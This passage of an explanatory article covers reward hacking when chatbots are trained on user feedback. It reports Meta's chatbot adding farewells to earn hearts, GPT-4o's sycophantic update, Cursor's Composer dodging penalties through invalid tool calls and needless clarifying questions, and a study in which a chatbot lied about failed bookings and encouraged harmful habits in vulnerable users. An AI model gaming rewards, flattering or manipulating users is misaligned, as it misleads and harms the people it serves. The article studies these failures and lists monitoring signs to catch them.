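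A twofold difference in hearts could lead to a fourfold rise in goodbyes because picking the best of several answers amplifies small preferences. Suppose each of four answers has a 0.72% chance of containing "bye", and the preference model always chooses an answer with "bye" when there is one. After a single round, the chosen answer will contain "bye" 2.8% of the time, almost four times the original rate. The match with the aggressive version is a coincidence, since the real training had many rounds and a less consistent preference.

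But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. Even if the extra farewells, 2.1% of messages, drew hearts at twice the usual rate as earlier ones did, they would raise the average by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think most of the rise came from a change in tone. The trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers barely changed in length. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

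Ending conversations early could also inflate the measured gain, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. If a user who would have left one heart in ten prompts now leaves one in nine, the rate rises by 11% with no extra hearts. Data on hearts per user or prompts per user would help rule this out.

### Why good predictions weren't enough

The unwanted goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking because they raise the score without improving the answer. A warmer tone is harder to classify, since some users may like it.

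*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a stricter definition of reward hacking. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward for the behaviour of some base policy, such as the chatbot before this training. Second, a policy optimised for the proxy must end up with a lower true reward than the base policy. One example uses a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. In normal driving, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

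It is unclear whether Meta's aggressive version counts as reward hacking by this definition. It received more hearts and was less helpful by the annotators' standards, but nobody measured whether users were worse off overall.

The preference model still predicted hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but within the published confidence intervals. Hearts failed as a measure of good answers, and the test on ten earlier versions hadn't checked for that.

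A simple model shows how the connection can look sound beforehand. Suppose a chatbot's heart rate is

h = q + b,

where q reflects the quality of its answers and b its habit of saying goodbye. While nobody is optimising for hearts, b may hardly differ from one version to the next. If the two are unrelated and q varies four times as much as b, the correlation between hearts and quality is 1 / √(1 + 1/16), or 0.97. Once hearts become the reward, the chatbot gains as much from raising b as from raising q, and saying goodbye is much easier to learn than giving better answers.

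Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong. Measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward there. Then

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If more training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 but χ² to 9, the lower limit falls to about −0.4, and the policy may now be worse than the one it started from. Meta's 0.95 can't serve as r here, because it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts across whole chatbots. The formula needs the correlation with the true reward across individual answers.

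Even with unbiased labels, a preference model can fail under optimisation because it was trained on too little data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" preference model in place of human judges and training proxy models on its labels. As a policy optimised against a proxy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. A KL penalty did not noticeably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from that point.

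Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. In their experiments the labels came from the gold model itself, so more data always brought the proxy closer to the target. With hearts, more data would teach the preference model more exactly what earns a heart, goodbyes included.

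A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a preference model will work well as a training reward. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some preference models did well on the benchmark and at choosing the best of several answers, but gave worse results as rewards in reinforcement learning. These models were built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts.

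### Refusals and unsafe requests

People rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the preference model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier. This reduced the bias only slightly, so they dropped the filter and relied on the separate safety reward.

That reward didn't fully offset the bias. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to about 12.7% in both versions trained for hearts. An increase is what one would expect, but it is hard to say how much of it is chance without the number of test prompts. The paper's introduction says that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which overstates the results, particularly for the aggressive version.

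### What Han and colleagues propose

The team limited reward hacking by trying several weights for the heart reward and favouring a moderate one. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also gets a high helpfulness score. Suppose a user types gibberish, and the chatbot can reply with a farewell (heart score 0.06, helpfulness score 0.4) or a request for clarification (heart score 0.02, helpfulness score 1.5). The farewell wins if only the heart score counts. With a minimum helpfulness score of 1.0, the request for clarification wins, but a farewell could still win when the user really is leaving.

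This is a sensible fix for goodbyes, because the helpfulness model can detect an answer that ignores the user. It would be less effective against falsehoods that sound helpful. The heart model would not reliably catch those either, since the team found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

They also propose larger preference models that reason before scoring, cleaner training data, and better tools for seeing how a chatbot's behaviour has changed. They suggest optimising for retention or trust as well. Retention is closer to what Meta wants, but they warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual answers. Laidlaw and colleagues would change the penalty for diverging from the original model. In their chatbot experiment, which used a larger preference model as the true reward, the original model scored 16.37, and optimising without a penalty reduced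 this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty, which penalises very unusual answers more severely, gave 16.94.

### Users or annotators

Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgments may not match what ordinary users want. In their view, a chatbot should satisfy its users, and users' reactions are better evidence of what they want than annotators' opinions.

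*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this from a small dataset. Crowdworkers held 314 conversations with chatbots, then rated how much they had liked each one and how closely the chatbot's style matched their own. The two ratings correlated at 0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in factual ones. When outsiders rated the stylistic similarity instead, its correlation with the users' preferences was weak. But the outsiders also disagreed with one another, and a person who enjoyed a conversation may give it high marks for everything.

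The argument is strongest for matters of taste, such as tone, where the user is the best authority. It is much weaker for accuracy, because people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know and can't tell whether the answer is right. Hearts also come from the few users who choose to leave them, and those users may want something different from everyone else. Meta seems to have accepted some of these limits in practice. Even the aggressive version gave more than three-quarters of the reward weight to models trained on annotators' judgments, and *CharacterFlywheel* later advised against using predicted thumbs-ups directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

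## Warning signs when a model is optimised against user signals

Meta could easily count its chatbot's unwanted goodbyes once someone thought to do so, but a developer about to train a chatbot on user signals doesn't know which habit to look for. The usual checks can pass while the chatbot gets worse, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly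 users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a new use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The combined model also did well in offline tests generally, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Expert testers also talk to each new model before release. Some said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called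 this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down among their measures, and the update had added the same signal to the reward. This made the A/B test a weaker check than it seemed, because if training teaches a chatbot to earn thumbs-up by flattery, the flattery also improves the test result.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't publish the weights, but a small example shows how it could happen. Suppose the primary reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.3, while the thumbs reward favours the flattering one by 0.5. If thumbs have a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the honest answer leads by

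0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w.

With w = 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.22. With w = 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training moves the chatbot towards it, although the primary reward is still higher for the honest answer. A developer who records only the total reward will see it rise. Recording each reward separately would show the primary reward falling, as helpfulness did in Meta's experiment with hearts.

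OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try models early, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Blocking releases over such faults is probably the most important change, because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had.

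### A win rate that was too high

Meta had a different kind of failure with its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model behind them, which Meta trained to increase engagement and tested on users for a week at a time. Meta measured engagement breadth, which is the average share of the test period in which users were active, and depth, which is the average amount of activity among active users.

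Before a release, Meta also calculates two win rates, each measuring how often a preference model scores the new version's answer above the old version's for the same prompt. One uses conversations with the public (user traffic) and the other uses conversations with staff and contractors (internal traffic), apparently with a separate preference model for each. The table covers the versions since the public launch.

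| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

In version 12, the win rate reached its highest level on user traffic but fell well below 50% on internal traffic. Engagement depth dropped by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth barely changed. Meta attributes these results to training that had pushed the chatbot towards unusual answers, which the preference model couldn't judge reliably. Meta now tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treats a large gap between the two as a warning.

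The table supports the warning about gaps better than it supports the 65% limit. Versions 10, 11 and 14 all exceeded 65% on one of the measures, and all three increased engagement. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%, and another passage in the paper gives the limit as 70%. The gap between the two win rates was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and no more than 6 for any other. One failure can't establish a precise threshold, and with 1,000 prompts of each kind, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about four points.

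The second win rate was useful because it came from different conversations. Meta also has a preference model of another design, which compares two answers directly. On user traffic, this model preferred version 12 in 66.8% of cases, so using a model of a different design on the same conversations would have given little warning.

### When the preference model goes out of date

A preference model can also become less accurate as the chatbot and its users change. Meta's model from September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on the latest batch of data it had trained on, but only 57.2% on the next batch, from October. On conversations the annotators had held themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Adding the October data to the training set raised the October figures to 72.1% and 64.4%, respectively.

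Testing the preference model on new human judgments before each round of training would reveal such a drop, if the judgments are reliable. In one experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each pair. When the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label, accuracy stayed at 59.0% after training. The same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

The prompts also need to be recent. Meta trained the same starting model twice, once with prompts from conversations with the latest version and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training with the recent prompts gave 10.6% more engagement depth.

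### Tracing a habit to its source

Meta also tracks what it calls stylistic artefacts, such as length, formatting and emojis. For each one, a small program either checks whether an answer has a feature, such as the phrase "I feel like", or counts something, such as emojis. Meta uses these results to compare preferred answers with rejected ones, much as in an audit of labels. During training, it also compares the candidate answers that the preference model accepts as training examples with those it rejects, and checks the chatbot's own answers after each stage.

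Counting how often a phrase appears at each stage of training helps locate the cause of its spread. Suppose "mind blown" appears in 2% of both preferred and rejected answers in the labelled data, but in 6% of the candidates the preference model accepts and 2% of those it rejects. The labels don't favour the phrase, so the fault is probably in the preference model. If accepted and rejected candidates use the phrase equally often, but it spreads during reinforcement learning, the developer should look for another cause, starting with the prompts.

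To reduce emojis in its chatbot's answers, Meta removed them from the text that the preference model saw, so that model couldn't reward them directly. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concludes that the chatbot was imitating emojis from earlier conversation turns in the prompts. This is plausible, but the preference model may also have rewarded cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis. Meta has since removed repetitive phrases and broken formatting from its prompts and training examples, which cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

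Such counts are useful only if they are consistent. The main text of *CharacterFlywheel* reports a spike in emojis in versions 11 and 12 and links it to the fall in engagement. However, the appendix lists a smaller share of answers with emojis for those versions (15.9% and 16.7%) than for version 10 (20.2%).

### Four biases in thumbs and continued conversations

Meta trained models to predict five user signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two agreed well with the preference model. But Meta found four biases in its user signals that a chatbot could exploit if it were trained directly on those signals.

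The first warning sign is delayed feedback. Users often give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows a clarifying question, but not to the question itself. A model trained on these ratings therefore undervalues the question that made the good answer possible and favours a long, immediate answer.

Users also tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The same bias led Meta's other chatbot to say "bye".

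The ratio of positive to negative feedback varies with what people are doing, such as romantic role-play or making images. A model can therefore predict feedback by recognising the activity without judging the answer. Suppose 90% of thumbs in role-play are positive, compared with 60% for images. A mediocre line of role-play may then outscore an excellent picture. This does no harm when the developer compares two answers to the same prompt, unless one of them changes the activity, for example by turning a request for a picture into flirtation. It matters when the developer uses scores to choose among prompts. Meta found a similar problem with its preference model, which gave lower scores in long conversations. When Meta selected the lowest-scoring prompts as the "difficult" ones, it got four times too many from role-play and romance. It now selects prompts for which the scores of several answers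 vary widely.

Satisfaction can also carry over from earlier turns. A user who liked the last three answers may give a thumbs-up to a poor fourth one, so the model learns to infer the user's mood from the conversation so far. A model trained without the final answer, like the question-only model for Stack Exchange, would show how much of the signal this explains.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta uses the two signals only to help rank candidate answers. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits the damage because every example is an answer the chatbot already writes. Picking one of four candidates, for example, can at most quadruple the share of answers with a farewell. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update makes high-scoring answers more common in the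 next round. Ranking still carries some risk, because Meta builds a new set of examples for each version and small increases can add up.

### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors collect a more direct signal. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

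0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent when the chance is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was mainly that programmers saw fewer unwanted ones.

Acceptance doesn't show how useful a suggestion was. Under the simplified reward, completing an obvious bracket with a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, while a helpful block of code with a 40% chance earns 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size, which should reduce this problem.

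Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a process that can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average. An invalid call carried no penalty because Cursor originally discarded those examples. The behaviour stopped when Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures.

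Composer later began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, so reading a few conversations might not have revealed a problem. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and the rate was falling steeply. Cursor then changed the reward to stabilise it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is reasonable for code, which often fails visibly, although it was monitoring that exposed the clarifying questions. Users are much less likely to complain about an answer that flatters them. The same issues may soon affect other companies. GitHub uses data from its Copilot coding assistant for training unless users opt out, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub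 Copilot to train on user data by default*.

### When users prefer the less helpful chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. The study first compared 11 language models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models approved of the user's actions 48% more often than people did, excluding the many answers that took no clear position. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one example from KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, a person had left rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and a model replied that they had done the best they could.

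The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. A random half talked to a sycophantic version. The table compares their responses with the other group's.

| Measure | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% |
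| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

In two more experiments, 1,605 people read a dilemma and imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply. Sycophantic replies had larger effects in these experiments, raising participants' belief that they were in the right by 62% and 43%. Telling people that a reply came from an AI model made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

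These ratings would make misleading preference labels. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If a developer randomly paired sycophantic conversations with others and labelled the higher-rated one in each pair as better, about 59% of the labels would favour the sycophantic conversation, ignoring ties.

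The experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), compares two extremes. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People may have disliked constant disapproval more than they liked flattery, and a chatbot that weighed both sides might have earned the best ratings. Also, no one judged who was really at fault in the live conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The Reddit dilemmas don't have this second problem. The results are good evidence that users' approval can rise while their judgment gets worse, but they don't show how large the effect would be in ordinary use.

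After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. If a company measures satisfaction by whether users come back, flattery may improve that measure too, since study participants expected to return to the sycophantic chatbot more often. It would be better to ask users weeks later how their decisions had turned out, or to have independent people judge the advice.

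### Harm to a small group of users

A chatbot can also treat a few users badly while behaving well with everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had another language model play the users and rate the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. They then retrained the chatbot, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, and repeated the process with new conversations.

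About 128,000 opening prompts covered four situations, and the chatbot learned a different way of raising its ratings in each:

- When users described an addiction or another harmful habit, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.

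At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour in their feedback. In a more realistic version of the first situation, only 2% did. The chatbot saw notes about each user, similar to ChatGPT's memory, which described the 2% as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. It learned to encourage the harmful habits of the 2% and to give the rest appropriate advice.

The chatbot can earn higher ratings through this kind of targeting whenever it can tell the groups apart. Suppose a harmful answer raises a vulnerable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The answer then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A note calling someone gullible may be enough. The clue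 can also have nothing to do with vulnerability. In a test with equal numbers of both groups, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use colour preference to tell them apart.

Average scores can easily miss such behaviour. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. Reading random conversations isn't much better. If the chatbot misbehaves with 90% of the vulnerable users, 1.8% of conversations contain harmful answers, and a reviewer must read about 165 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A more direct test is to change the notes about a user while keeping the request the same. Williams and colleagues did this with two nearly identical users, and the chatbot's advice changed with the description.

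Two safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three-quarters of the training set, improved scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking users out of the booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this, although its input included the failed booking and its instructions were to treat hiding an error as deception.

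Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning almost never stopped it from giving harmful advice. The reasoning usually justified the advice as being for the user's own good.

The simulation made manipulation easier than it would be in practice. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good experience soon afterwards. Real users also give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings less often and less consistently than a language model does. The experiment can't show how often real chatbots learn to manipulate users, but it shows that feedback from a small group can be enough for a model to learn it. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. The notes in the simulation are therefore plausible.

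### What to monitor

The thresholds below are starting points. A developer should compare each measure with its usual variation between model versions and decide before training which signs will lead them to stop a release.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward rises while the main reward falls | A secondary signal is outweighing the main one | Reduce the weight of the secondary signal and train again from an earlier checkpoint |
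| The win rate exceeds about 65% | The chatbot has found answers that the preference model overrates | Have people compare the highest-scoring answers with the previous version's |
| Win rates from two sources differ by more than about 10 points | The chatbot is overfitting to one source | Stop training and collect human judgments where the preference models disagree |
| The preference model predicts new human judgments less accurately | The model is out of date | Retrain it on recent conversations before continuing |
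| A phrase, format or length changes sharply between checkpoints | The chatbot has learned a stylistic shortcut | Find the stage where the change begins, then correct the labels, preference model or prompts |
| Edits fall, or clarifying questions and failed tool calls rise | The chatbot is avoiding tasks that might earn a penalty | Include avoided tasks in the reward, and check whether the questions were necessary |
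| Users like the new version but expert testers are uneasy | The user signals don't capture a fault | Delay the release and build a test for what the testers noticed |
| Thumbs or return visits rise, but independent ratings of the advice don't | Users are rewarding flattery or something else that doesn't help them | Stop using the signal as a direct reward |
| Advice changes with irrelevant details about the user | The chatbot is targeting a group | Test matched users who differ in one detail, and remove the feedback that rewards the difference |
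| A safety judge rejects a growing share of training conversations | The reward favours harmful answers | Change the reward, since filtering alone may leave subtler versions |
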